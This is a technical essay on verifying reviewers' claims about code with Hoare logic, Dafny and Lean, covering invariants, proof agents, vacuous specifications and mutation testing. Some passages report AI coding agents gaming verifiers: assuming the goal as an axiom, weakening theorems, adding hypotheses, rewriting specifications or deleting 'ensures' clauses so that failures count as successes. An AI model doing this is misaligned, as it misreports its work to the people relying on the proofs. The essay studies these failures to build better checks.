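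An incomplete invariant can be more misleading than none. Suppose the invariant keeps the equation but omits i ≤ n. With total = 100 and n = 3, the state i = 4 and sum = 133 satisfies the equation, and the loop has ended because i is not below n. A solver could return this state as a counterexample, but split(100, 3) never reaches i = 4 and ends with sum = 100. For code with loops, a counterexample therefore refutes the claim only if running the program from the same starting values reproduces the failure.

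Whether a claim needs an invariant also depends on the tool. According to AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants*, GNATprove, a verifier for Ada programs, automatically unrolls simple for-loops of at most 20 iterations, which gives the prover the loop's exact meaning. GNATprove could therefore prove a claim about a split for exactly three people without an invariant, but it would need one to prove the claim for every n.

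An invariant strong enough to prove one claim may be too weak to prove another. For example, *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* has to add r ≥ 0 and n > 0 to Hoare's invariant for his division loop to prove that the loop stops.

### Claims that no verifier can settle

Better invariants and faster solvers reduce the number of undecided claims but can't eliminate them. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (2025) gives a short argument for this. The command skip does nothing, so the triple {true} skip {A} is valid exactly when A is true. A proof system that could prove every valid triple could therefore prove every true statement of arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule that out.

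The skip example is artificial, but hard mathematics also turns up in ordinary-looking code. *CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, each with a formal specification. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, two of its tasks depended on conjectures that were open at the time. One concerned the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd x with 3x + 1. A reviewer who says that a function following this sequence until it reaches 1 always terminates is asserting the Collatz conjecture.

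Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it terminates. In 1953, Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, as Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues recount in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. If a claim about a program's result is false, and a computer can evaluate its precondition and postcondition, one could eventually find the failure by running the program on every possible input, giving each a little more time in every round. In principle, only true claims of this kind stay undecided forever. In practice, finding the failing input may take too much computation, so one can't treat an undecided claim as true. Unlike a claim about a program's result, a claim that a program always stops can't be refuted by any finite run.

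Cook showed that Hoare's rules are relatively complete, meaning that only the implications between assertions must be proved outside the rules. *Making Relational Hoare Logic Alignment Complete* (2022) notes that the assertion language must also be able to express the weakest preconditions. Whole-number arithmetic with addition and multiplication can express them, so a suitable invariant exists for every true claim about a loop over whole numbers. If the verifier fails to prove a true claim, either nobody has found that invariant or the solver couldn't establish one of the implications, and neither is evidence that the reviewer misread the code.

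### Who should supply the invariants

A bad invariant can't get a false claim proved, because the verifier checks the invariant too. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple system based on this principle, in which a language model proposes one invariant for a C program and an established verifier, UAutomizer, does the checking. In one example, the goal is to prove that x ≠ 700 after a loop. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't rule out 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 is a multiple of 7.

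Quokka sends the verifier two queries at the same time. The first checks whether the invariant holds, and the second checks whether the target claim holds assuming the invariant. If both checks succeed, the target is proved. If the second finds a violation, the target is refuted, even if the invariant is wrong. An assumption can only remove runs of the program, so any failure that remains is real. In all other cases the result is undecided.

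Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 programs from a verification competition, averaging 52 lines. The verifier confirmed invariants from GPT-5.2 for 710 programs and from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, for 342. Most of the gain was in speed, because the study focused on programs that UAutomizer could solve alone given enough time. With a 60-second limit, GPT-5.2's invariants settled 21 programs that UAutomizer had not, but with 500 seconds they settled only one more. Quokka with GPT-5.2 also solved 24 of 47 harder programs that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes.

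The researchers also checked 50 timeouts by hand. The proposed invariant was wrong in only seven. In 23, the model had repeated the target claim exactly or almost exactly, which gave the verifier no new information. In another six, the invariant was correct but the target claim was false. Most of these timeouts were therefore not errors, but counting them all as successes would have accepted false claims.

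Who writes the invariants affects what a test of reviewers measures. If the reviewer writes them, each invariant is another claim about the code for the verifier to check. A reviewer who writes i·q + min(i, r) has probably followed the loop. But some reviewers who understand a loop can't write its invariant, and their true claims would end up undecided.

A second model can supply the invariants instead of the reviewer, with the same helper model and budget used for every reviewer. The verdict then depends much less on the reviewer's skill at writing proofs. It also reveals less about the reviewer's reasoning, since the helper may understand the code better than the reviewer does. The helper must not edit the claim, or the verifier will check the helper's version instead of the reviewer's.

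Conventional tools such as UAutomizer are easier to keep constant across studies, but they will leave more claims undecided when the code has hard loops. A reviewer assigned difficult code would then have fewer claims proved or refuted than one assigned easy code. I expect a fixed helper model to work best for finding out whether a claim is true, with the reviewer writing invariants as a separate exercise.

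### How much proving agents can now decide

The original CLEVER evaluation required a model to write a formal specification from an English description, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, write the program and prove that the program met the reference. With ten minutes per task, the best systems completed one task out of 161.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* tested three coding agents on the benchmark, giving them at least an hour for each attempt and letting them search Lean's libraries and see its error messages. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 completed the whole sequence for 55, 56 and 35 tasks, respectively. They wrote a program and proved that it met the reference specification for 104, 105 and 77 tasks. Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the failures, as 80 of the 161 reference specifications were flawed. On the 78 tasks with a sound reference specification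 and no other defect, the agents proved their programs correct for 70, 72 and 53.

The agents could also report that a task was impossible, with an argument or counterexample. When they blamed the reference specification at the proof stage, they were right every time according to the audit, whose findings the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted. A successful proof was less reassuring, because a program can satisfy a mistaken specification. The agents proved programs correct against flawed references in 34, 33 and 24 cases.

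Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) have since gone further in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*. Their system, CoCo-Prover, tries automatic tactics on routine goals and saves expensive reasoning for the difficult ones. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it proved all 161 CLEVER tasks for about $100 and all 189 tasks in Verina, a similar benchmark, for about $245. The programs and specifications were fixed beforehand, so the system only had to write the proofs. The perfect score on CLEVER seems to conflict with the audit, which found four of the entries infeasible. CLEVER's developers have been correcting the benchmark, so the two studies may have used different versions.

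An undecided claim about a small function may need only another dollar's worth of computing to settle. Claims about whole repositories are harder to settle. On Vero, whose proof obligations are spread across a code repository, CoCo-Prover solved at most 26 of 43 tasks, and ordinary coding agents solved at most three.

### What a "proved" verdict rests on

Anyone who accepts a proof is also accepting several things that the proof doesn't establish:

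- The verifier works correctly.
- The verifier's model of the programming language matches what happens when the code runs.
- The proof adds no axioms beyond those that everyone agreed to.
- Nobody has left an assumption unproved or changed the claim along the way.

Amrollahi and colleagues say that soundness bugs in Lean's kernel have been rare, and they worry more about its inputs. One of their examples shows why the model of the programming language matters. For nearly a decade, the binary search in Java's standard library calculated a midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2, and the sum overflowed on very large arrays. They list this among the bugs that a specification catches and ordinary tests miss. But a proof that treats integers as unbounded would also have missed it, because the formula is always correct for unbounded integers.

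Added axioms and altered claims are a practical problem now that models write the proofs. Yao and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes finished a hard problem by assuming the goal as an axiom or by weakening the theorem. In the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often added a hypothesis to the theorem or rewrote a specification it was supposed to leave unchanged, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes.

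Yao and colleagues therefore accept a proof only after five checks. Lean confirms that the file contains no holes such as `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The theorem must match the original, and Lean lists every axiom the proof depends on. A language model then checks for proofs that are technically valid but empty, and people inspect a random sample. A Dafny file needs similar scrutiny. Adding `assume sum == total;` at the end of `split` would make the reviewer's claim pass, because Dafny accepts assumptions without proof.

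A proof that passes all of these checks may still establish very little, for example if no input can satisfy the claim's precondition.

### When to trust a proof and when to trust a test

If the verifier can't decide a claim, one can still test it. The usual objection is that tests cover only some of the inputs. Amrollahi and colleagues put a number on this. If a bug affects a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that k random tests all miss it is

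(1 − ε)ᵏ

If a bug affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Better test suites catch more bugs. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, they found that about a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong.

Amrollahi and colleagues want benchmarks for AI-written code to require proofs as well as tests. To see how large the gap between tests and proofs was, they had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write Lean programs for Verina and another benchmark, VeriBench. If a program passed the tests, the same model got up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, the model got up to 50 more to prove the program incorrect.

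| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed type-checking | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Proved incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |

I think the undecided programs, the paper's main evidence, are weak evidence against tests. The researchers concede that most of these programs are probably correct. The tests caught 131 wrong programs, and the search for counterexample proofs found none among the programs that passed. The experiment does measure how weak the provers were. The researchers expected a stronger prover to leave fewer programs undecided, and CoCo-Prover's perfect score on Verina suggests they were right, although it worked with the benchmark's own programs instead of newly written ones.

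Their case studies are better evidence that tests miss real bugs. The studies cover six bugs from three Python projects in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. In each case, the faulty code had passed the project's test suite. One bug was in a function from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. The function should list the derangements of a sequence, the rearrangements in which no element keeps its place. It compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original, which makes no difference if the original is already sorted. But given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] itself, in which nothing has moved.

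The Lean specification requires every candidate the filter accepts to differ from the original at every position. The corrected code satisfies it, and [1, 0] refutes the faulty version. The six formalizations had a median length of 28 lines, so the effort was modest. However, the researchers wrote each specification after someone had reported the bug, and they chose these six from about 20 attempts. The case shows the value of stating a general claim, but refuting that claim did not require a theorem prover. Once the property was written down, random tests on short unsorted lists would have found the SymPy bug almost immediately.

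Testing also has advantages that a better prover wouldn't remove. A test runs the actual program, with its compiler, libraries and hardware, while a proof is about a model of them. If a reviewer says that a change makes `split` faster on the company's servers, there is probably no usable formal model of those servers, but anyone can time the code. When a search for a proof fails, the claim may be false or just hard to prove, but a failing test shows that it is false. CoCo-Prover itself tests the intermediate lemmas that its models propose, first on random values and then on awkward cases such as boundary indices, to avoid spending money on trying to prove something false.

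The same idea applies to a reviewer's claims. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a security tool from the National University of Singapore. When the tool's language model judges code secure, the model must write the condition it relied on into the source as an assertion. A fuzzer, a program that generates and mutates inputs at high speed, then tries to violate the assertion, concentrating on inputs that come close.

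The article's main example is Little CMS, a color-management library. One of its functions checks an image's pixel format against its color space, but a special wildcard value skips the comparison. Someone reading the code would reasonably conclude that the number of color channels must match, yet a malicious file can specify 13 channels where the library expects one. The program crashes only much later, in a different function. The assertion `fmt.channels == cs.channels` lets the fuzzer find the mismatch where it first occurs.

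On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other AI agents. It also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which the developers have confirmed or fixed. It uses a fuzzer instead of an SMT solver because solvers struggle with pointer arithmetic, file parsing and outside libraries in large programs, but an assertion that survives fuzzing may still be false. When a violation is harmless, the model revises its assertion. In a test of the reviewer, though, even a harmless violation refutes the original claim, and the revised assertion should count as a new claim.

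Testing can be as conclusive as a proof when it covers every possible input. In one of Quokka's timeouts, the model proposed that two counters, c and y, were always equal. Both started at zero and went up by one on every pass, but the verifier ran out of time on a program with many high powers of y. The only input was a number from 0 to 5, so six runs would have covered every case.

The repaired split has no such limit on its inputs. Even after a thousand correct bills, the next one could be wrong, and the invariant rules that out. For a program that reads arbitrary files from the internet, I'd start with a fuzzer and try to prove only the small functions at its core. When production code is too complicated to verify, developers can write a simple version, prove the claim about that, and run both versions on many random inputs to check that they agree. The proof then covers only the simple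 version, and the tests are evidence that the production code behaves the same way.

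## Checking that a proved claim says enough

Suppose a reviewer approves the first version of split because "every share is at least 0". A verifier can prove this whenever total ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1, but it would also be true of a function that gave everyone nothing. If all that counts is whether the verifier can prove the claim, a reviewer does best by claiming very little, because a weaker claim is less likely to be false.

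This loophole matters more now that proofs are cheap. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with a formal specification. Given a correct program and its specification, the best of ten models produced an accepted proof on the first attempt for 13.82% of the problems. A few months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for every problem. They used Claude Opus 5.5, let it revise its proofs, and worked in Lean instead of Verus, the benchmark's own verifier. The median proof cost $1.20.

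Comparing the claim with a reference specification would show that it is too weak, but most code changes probably don't come with one. Without a specification, we can judge the claim by how many other versions of the code it would rule out.

### Proofs that establish nothing

The triple {P} S {true} is valid for every program S, because "true" holds in every final state. A Dafny method with no `ensures` clause has this postcondition. A reviewer's claim that "split returns a list of amounts" is almost as weak, because the compiler already guarantees it.

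A contradictory precondition has the same effect. A triple is valid when P implies wp(S, Q), and a P that no state satisfies implies everything. Suppose a reviewer writes, "For refunds, the shares add up to the total," which is false when total = −7 and n = 2. The translator writes total < 0 for "refunds" and then adds the usual precondition total ≥ 0. No number satisfies both, so the verifier proves the reviewer's false claim, and it would also prove that the shares never add up to the total.

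Even a satisfiable precondition can make a proof trivial, because any claim can be proved by assuming its own weakest precondition. For example, split doesn't always satisfy "the shares add up to the total", but the claim becomes trivial to prove with n·(total div n) = total as a precondition. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a cruder version of this trick, in which a language model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned every postcondition into a precondition. The researchers automatically rejected any proof that came with a changed specification. That defence doesn't work for a reviewer's claims, because the reviewer writes them and there is no original to compare them with.

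Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give exact definitions for these cases. For each input x that satisfies the precondition, let A(x) be the set of results that the postcondition allows. Then a specification is:

- vacuous if no input satisfies the precondition,
- infeasible if A(x) is empty for some allowed x,
- weak if A(x) contains more than one result for some allowed x,
- strong if some input satisfies the precondition and A(x) contains exactly one result for every such input.

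By these definitions, a claim with the postcondition "true" is weak, and only a claim with a contradictory precondition is vacuous. In the more common usage, both claims are vacuous because neither rules anything out. A proved claim about a program that terminates can't be infeasible, since the claim always allows the program's own result.

DafnyCert looks for contradictions by adding `assert false` at the end of the code that relies on the precondition. If Dafny proves the assertion, the assumptions contradict each other, but a failed proof doesn't rule out a contradiction, because the solver may have missed it. Finding an input that satisfies the precondition is more reliable. For split, the input total = 100 and n = 3 satisfies total ≥ 0 ∧ n ≥ 1, so the precondition doesn't contradict itself.

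*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) found that Houdini, a tool that predates language models, produces many contradictory preconditions. Houdini fills in templates to generate many candidate annotations for a Java method, then deletes each one that the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes preconditions instead of proving them, so it never refutes them, and the contradictory ones remain. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate of the methods tested, at 94.2% on one benchmark and 66.9% on another. But in 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid test input.

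### Counting the wrong programs a claim rules out

Software testers sometimes plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests fail. Claims can be tested in a similar way, by making mutants (copies of the program with one small fault each) and checking whether the claim is still true of each one. The mutation score is the share of mutants for which the claim is false.

Here are four mutants of the first version of split, with total ≥ 0 and n > 0, and what happens to three claims that are all true of the original:

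| Mutant | 100 cents, 3 people | "Every share is at least 0" | "There are n shares" | "Every share equals total div n" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q := 0 | 0, 0, 0 | True | True | False |
| q := total div n + 1 | 34, 34, 34 | True | True | False |
| n − 1 copies of q | 33, 33 | True | False | True |
| q := total div (n + 1) | 25, 25, 25 | True | True | False |
| Mutation score | | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

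The claims that there are n shares and that every share equals total div n together rule out all four mutants. They determine the result completely, so they form a strong specification in DafnyCert's sense. A perfect score shows that the claims determine what the program does, not that the program is correct, since split still loses the leftover cent. "The shares add up to the total" gets no score because it is false of split.

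The score also depends on the choice of mutants. The claim "No two shares differ by more than a cent" rules out none of these four, because each gives everyone the same amount. Yet the claim is half of what the billing team asked for, and it would rule out a mutant that gave the first person two extra cents. Four mutants are enough to illustrate the score but too few to grade a reviewer.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied the technique to 794 Dafny programs. Their tool makes 40 kinds of small change, such as swapping an operator or deleting a statement, and it produced 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification ruled out 82% of its mutants. One surviving mutant came from a method that should return the elements two arrays have in common. The postcondition required every returned element to be in both arrays, but it didn't require the method to return every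 shared element. The tool deleted the code that adds elements, so the method always returned an empty list, yet it still verified.

Most survivors are less informative. The researchers examined 284 of them by hand, which took one person eight hours. They traced 77 to real weaknesses in five specifications and couldn't reach a conclusion about 50. The other 157 were equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program. For example, changing the loop condition in the repaired split from i < n to i ≠ n creates an equivalent mutant. Since i starts at 0 and goes up by one until it reaches n, the loop makes the same passes under either condition. Any true claim about what split returns is also true of this mutant, so if it stays in the count, even a complete claim scores below 100%.

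The score can also be too high, because a verifier may reject a mutant for reasons unrelated to the claim. Suppose a reviewer of the repaired split claims only that sum ≥ 0, but the file still contains the invariant sum = i·q + min(i, r). A mutant that adds an extra cent on every pass breaks the invariant and fails to verify, although sum ≥ 0 is still true. Misu and colleagues checked the mutation-based completeness measure of FormalBench, a Java benchmark, and found that only 27% of its detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. The rest were timeouts and other verification failures. It is safer to count a mutant as ruled out only when some input makes it violate the claim. For every "False" in the table, 100 cents and three people is such an input.

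Silva and colleagues' certificate of weakness consists of a mutant that satisfies the specification and an input on which the mutant and the original return different results. This rules out equivalent mutants, which have no such input. One of their examples, whose specification the benchmark had labelled strong, is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with `result := 0`, which verified. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

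To certify that a specification is strong, DafnyCert generates a small program that calls the method twice with the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's precondition and postcondition, so the proof succeeds only if they allow a single result for that input. The tool automatically produced a certificate of strength or weakness for 91.3% of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. In one of them, VeriEquivBench, a language model wrote two specifications for each problem, one meant to be strong and one meant to be weak. Among files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In the other benchmark, people assigned the labels, and they labelled 19 weak specifications as strong.

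A weak specification in this sense may still be good enough. The billing team's own specification is weak, because it allows 34, 33 and 33 but also 33, 34 and 33. If the team doesn't care who gets the extra cent, the specification needs nothing more. So a certificate of weakness shows that a claim allows more than one result, and someone still has to decide whether the difference matters.

### Three meanings of "verified"

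Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied how much the word "verified" conveys about programs written by language models. They distinguish three "surfaces" on which such a program can fail:

- Surface A is verifier acceptance: does the verifier accept the proof?
- Surface B is syntactic binding: does the proof refer to the specification?
- Surface C is semantic fidelity: does the specification capture what the user wanted?

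They measured B only on programs that had passed A, and C only on programs that had passed both.

Their check for Surface B, the ensures-binding gate, applies to systems that keep the specification and the implementation in separate Dafny files. A method passes if at least one of its `ensures` clauses names a predicate or function from the specification file. The gate only looks up names, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds and needs no solver.

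For the first experiment, they rebuilt a 2025 system by Li and colleagues in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of coding problems, with ten attempts at each problem:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
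| Of those, passing the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the programs Dafny accepted had no postcondition at all. The example in the original prompt had none either, so the model was following its instructions. The example instead had `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny had still proved some things about these programs, such as that they terminate, but nothing about whether their answers were right. Of the 1,625 accepted programs, 1,519 passed HumanEval's basic tests. The other 106 were wrong but could have been advertised as verified. The researchers blame the practice of reporting a single verification rate, not Li and colleagues' system.

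The 94.7% is better evidence of empty verification than the 1.9%. Verifying a method that has no postcondition proves nothing about its result, whereas a program can fail the gate merely because of how its postcondition is written. The researchers caution that the gate is syntactic and can reject meaningful postconditions. It would reject `ensures q == total / n` for split, because that clause names no predicate from a specification file. It would also accept `ensures Fair(q)` even if the specification file defined Fair as true of every number. On HumanEval, 3.4% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that failed the gate, and some of those postconditions may have been good.

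On HumanEval, 80.2% of the programs with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of those without one. The other two problem sets show smaller gaps in the same direction. These gaps don't show that writing postconditions makes code worse, because the model chose when to write one and may have done so more often on difficult problems. The researchers say that their data can't identify the cause.

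The second experiment used the researchers' own system, VCG, which produces Rust programs and enforces the gate on every verified component, so all of these programs passed Surfaces A and B. On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 short problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. An incomplete specification could have caused these failures, as could a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the test software or in the benchmark's expected answers. The researchers didn't determine how often each was the cause.

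The programs that passed the tests give more direct evidence about specifications. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which covers the precondition and postcondition. So the code in this group was usually right, but the system had often proved less about it than required.

A similar gate for reviewers could require every approval to include at least one claim about the function's result. "Split doesn't change total" would fail because it doesn't mention the shares. Like the original, this gate would be quick to run but easy to satisfy with an empty claim, so it could only be a first filter.

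### Testing a claim on known results

A claim with enough content should accept right results and reject wrong ones. Misu and colleagues turn this into Hoare triples in which the program is just a list of values. For split, one of them would be:

{true} total := 100; n := 3; shares := [33, 33, 33] {total ≥ 0 ∧ n ≥ 1 ⇒ every share equals total div n}

Spec-Harness, their tool, replaces the body of a Java method with fixed inputs and a fixed output in this way. The body's loops are gone, so the verifier needs no invariants for them. The tool tries to prove both the triple and its opposite, and it ignores any case in which neither proof succeeds. It then reports four scores:

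- Postcondition correctness is the share of known results that the postcondition accepts.
- Postcondition completeness is the share of altered results that it rejects.
- Precondition correctness is the share of valid inputs that the precondition admits.
- Precondition completeness is the share of inputs on which the method fails that the precondition excludes.

"Every share is at least 0" accepts the known result 33, 33, 33, but also 34, 33, 33 and 32, 33, 33. It would score perfectly for postcondition correctness and poorly for completeness. The separate scores help because a specification's precondition can be too strong while its postcondition is too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a function swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The verified specification's precondition excludes valid inputs such as "+", and its postcondition requires only that a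 lowercase letter become some capital letter, not the matching one.

Misu and colleagues scored almost 15,000 verified specifications from two older tools and six language models, using five known results per method and up to five altered versions of each result. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the right results and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When the researchers let the coding agent Codex see its scores while it worked, the share of methods for which it met both thresholds on results it had not seen rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the other.

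The scores are a rough guide. Two experienced Java programmers judged 100 of the specifications, and the tool's combined postcondition score matched their verdict on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs, which the combined score doesn't count. Spec-Harness also ignores frame conditions, so a reviewer would get no credit for the claim that nothing else changes. If no test reaches a branch of the code, a wrong claim about that branch goes unnoticed.

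In a code review, the source of the known results affects what the score measures. Spec-Harness gets them from a reference implementation assumed to be correct. If the results come from running `split`, they test the reviewer's description of the code, and the claim "every share equals total div n" scores perfectly. The same claim fails if the billing team supplies the results and wants 100 cents split into 34, 33 and 33. Mixing results from both sources would make the score impossible to interpret.

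### Running the postcondition

Xie and colleagues check the same thing about postconditions without a solver. Their tool, Post2Exe, converts a postcondition into a Rust program that takes an input and a result and returns true or false. They run this checker on positive cases, which pair an input with the right result, and on negative cases, which pair an input with a wrong one. They get wrong results by running faulty versions of the program the postcondition describes, some written by a language model and some made by automatic mutation, and by altering right results directly. The median problem in VeriContest has 2,610 negative cases.

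They used Post2Exe to check the benchmark's own specifications, which human experts also reviewed. It could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those were incomplete. One was for a problem that involves finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification didn't require each position to be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8.

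On the same problem, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write the specification, the program and the proof. It wrote a correct binary search, but the only postcondition it proved was that the result contains two numbers. Verus accepted the proof and the program passed every test, so only the checks on the specification exposed the weak postcondition. A reviewer who approved this program because "it returns two numbers" would be right, but would not have shown any understanding of the search.

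Post2Exe can't run every postcondition. For example, it can't check a statement about all whole numbers one at a time, because there are infinitely many. Experts examined the 152 postconditions that the tool couldn't convert and found 13 more that were incomplete. Among the LeetCode problems, conversion failed for 5.3% of the easy ones and 18.0% of the hard ones, so the automatic check is missing most often on hard problems, where a person is also most likely to overlook something. Serbanuta and colleagues had similar trouble when they rewrote the specifications for Lean. Test suites could validate only 658 of their 1,007 versions. For the rest, they relied on reviews by an AI agent, which covered only a sample in some groups. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) combines the two methods by trying a solver first and running the specification if the solver reaches no conclusion.

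### Proving a test from the claim alone

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, use ordinary-looking tests in an unusual way. When a Dafny test calls a method, the verifier ignores the method's body and tries to prove the test's assertions from the precondition and postcondition alone. For the version of split that returns only the common share, a test might be:

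```
var q := split(100, 4);
assert q == 25;
```

Dafny can't prove the assertion from the postcondition q ≥ 0, because that postcondition also allows q = 7. It can prove the assertion from the postcondition q = total div n.

The researchers removed all the specifications and proof annotations from 110 Dafny programs, each with comments and tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel and receiving the verifier's error messages, restored enough of them for Dafny to accept 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts. Of the restored preconditions and postconditions, 96.4% were logically equivalent to those written by experts.

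An examination of 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, excluding syntax errors and timeouts, found seven in which the program satisfied its specification but the tests failed because a postcondition was weak or missing. Without the tests, the verifier would have accepted all seven. The number is low partly because the models had access to the tests while they worked, which made it clear that an empty specification would fail. A reviewer who writes claims without seeing such tests has less reason to be specific.

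Four faulty specifications passed the original tests. Three had weaker preconditions than the comments required. The fourth was for a method that may return any position where a value occurs in a list, but its postcondition guaranteed the first position. A test that the result is 0 or 3 can't reveal this fault, because "the result is 0" implies "the result is 0 or 3". The researchers caught all four faults by adding negative tests, which are statements that Dafny should not be able to prove. Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected the specifications.

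The fourth fault is a mistake only if someone treats the claim as a requirement, because a later version that returned another valid position would then look wrong. As a description of the code, the claim is true, since the method does return the first position, and it is more specific than the comments.

Tests of any kind miss requirements that nobody thought to test. If the billing team's examples all used totals that n divides, such as 100 cents for four people and 90 for three, "every share equals total div n" would pass them all, and the examples would not reveal the missing cent. Demanding stronger claims does not help either when the reviewer has mistaken the code's behaviour for the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models' specifications let faulty programs through more often because the faulty code had misled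 the model than because the specification was merely too weak.

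## How well models write specifications for existing code

Suppose a reviewer of the repaired split, which turns 100 cents and three people into 34, 33 and 33, writes a claim directly in JML, a specification language for Java:

```
//@ ensures (\sum int i; 0 <= i && i < n; \result[i]) == total;
```

This means that the shares add up to the total, which is true of the repaired version. But verifiers for JML generally can't reason about `\sum`, so the reviewer would get no credit on a test that accepts only proofs. The same difficulty affects most studies that ask a model to specify existing code. A model may score low because it misread the program, because it had not learned the notation, or because the prover couldn't complete the proof. Many published scores also come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

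### The first benchmarks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) used specifications to test code comprehension in *SpecEval* because a specification has to hold on every path through a program, whereas predicting the output for one input requires following only one path. They collected 204 Java programs, averaging about 20 lines, each with a JML specification that three experts had checked. Six models judged whether a given specification was correct, chose the best of four, filled in a blank in a specification, and wrote all the specifications for a program from scratch. To mark the answers, the researchers ran each program on about 15 test cases and counted a specification as correct if no run violated it.

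| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a specification | 81% | 65% | 57% | 50% |
| Choosing the best of four | 90% | 68% | 61% | 31% |
| Filling in a blank | 41% | 34% | 30% | 11% |
| Writing: how much was true | 83% | 73% | 62% | 30% |
| Writing: how much of the experts' specification it covered | 34% | 25% | 17% | 4% |

Most of what GPT-4 wrote was true, but it covered only a third of what the experts had specified. It is easier to write a true specification than a complete one. For example, "every share is at least 0" is true but incomplete.

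The models also did the tasks on five rewritten versions of each program, with renamed variables, swapped branches and other changes that don't affect behaviour. Ma and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to such changes, but GPT-4's coverage rose from 34% on the original programs to between 46% and 51% on the rewritten ones, including those with random variable names. Random names shouldn't make a program easier to understand, so part of the difference probably comes from the scoring.

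Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) checked specifications with proofs instead of tests in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*. Their benchmark, FormalBench, began with 966 short Java programs written by a language model. They removed programs that failed tests or that they found to be wrong when checking by hand, which left 700. They then rewrote these in 18 ways that don't change what a program does, such as turning a for-loop into a while-loop, which gave another 6,219. They used the verifier OpenJML to check whether each specification held, and a mutation score to measure how complete it was.

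When prompts included no examples, GPT-4o did best of the 14 models tested, and OpenJML verified the specifications it wrote for 11.2% of the 700 programs. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score with any prompt, 16.6%, when given worked examples and step-by-step instructions. Prompts tailored to each type of error let the three strongest models repair some of their failures, which raised the success rate from about 16% to 20%.

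Most successes were on straight-line code and branches. On programs with loops, fewer than 10% of the specifications verified, and nested loops were especially hard. Better prompts helped mainly with programs without loops. One reason is that a postcondition for straight-line code can copy the code. In one verified example, the method returns `x % 2 != 0` and the model's postcondition is that the result equals `x % 2 != 0`. A loop contains no such expression to copy, so the model has to work out the combined effect of all the iterations and then find an invariant that lets the verifier prove it.

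The specifications that verified had high completeness scores, often above 80%. These scores are less impressive than they look, partly because of the flaw Misu and colleagues found in how FormalBench counts rejected mutants. The average also leaves out every specification that failed to verify, so CodeLlama-34B can have a perfect completeness score with a success rate of 0.1%, or about one program.

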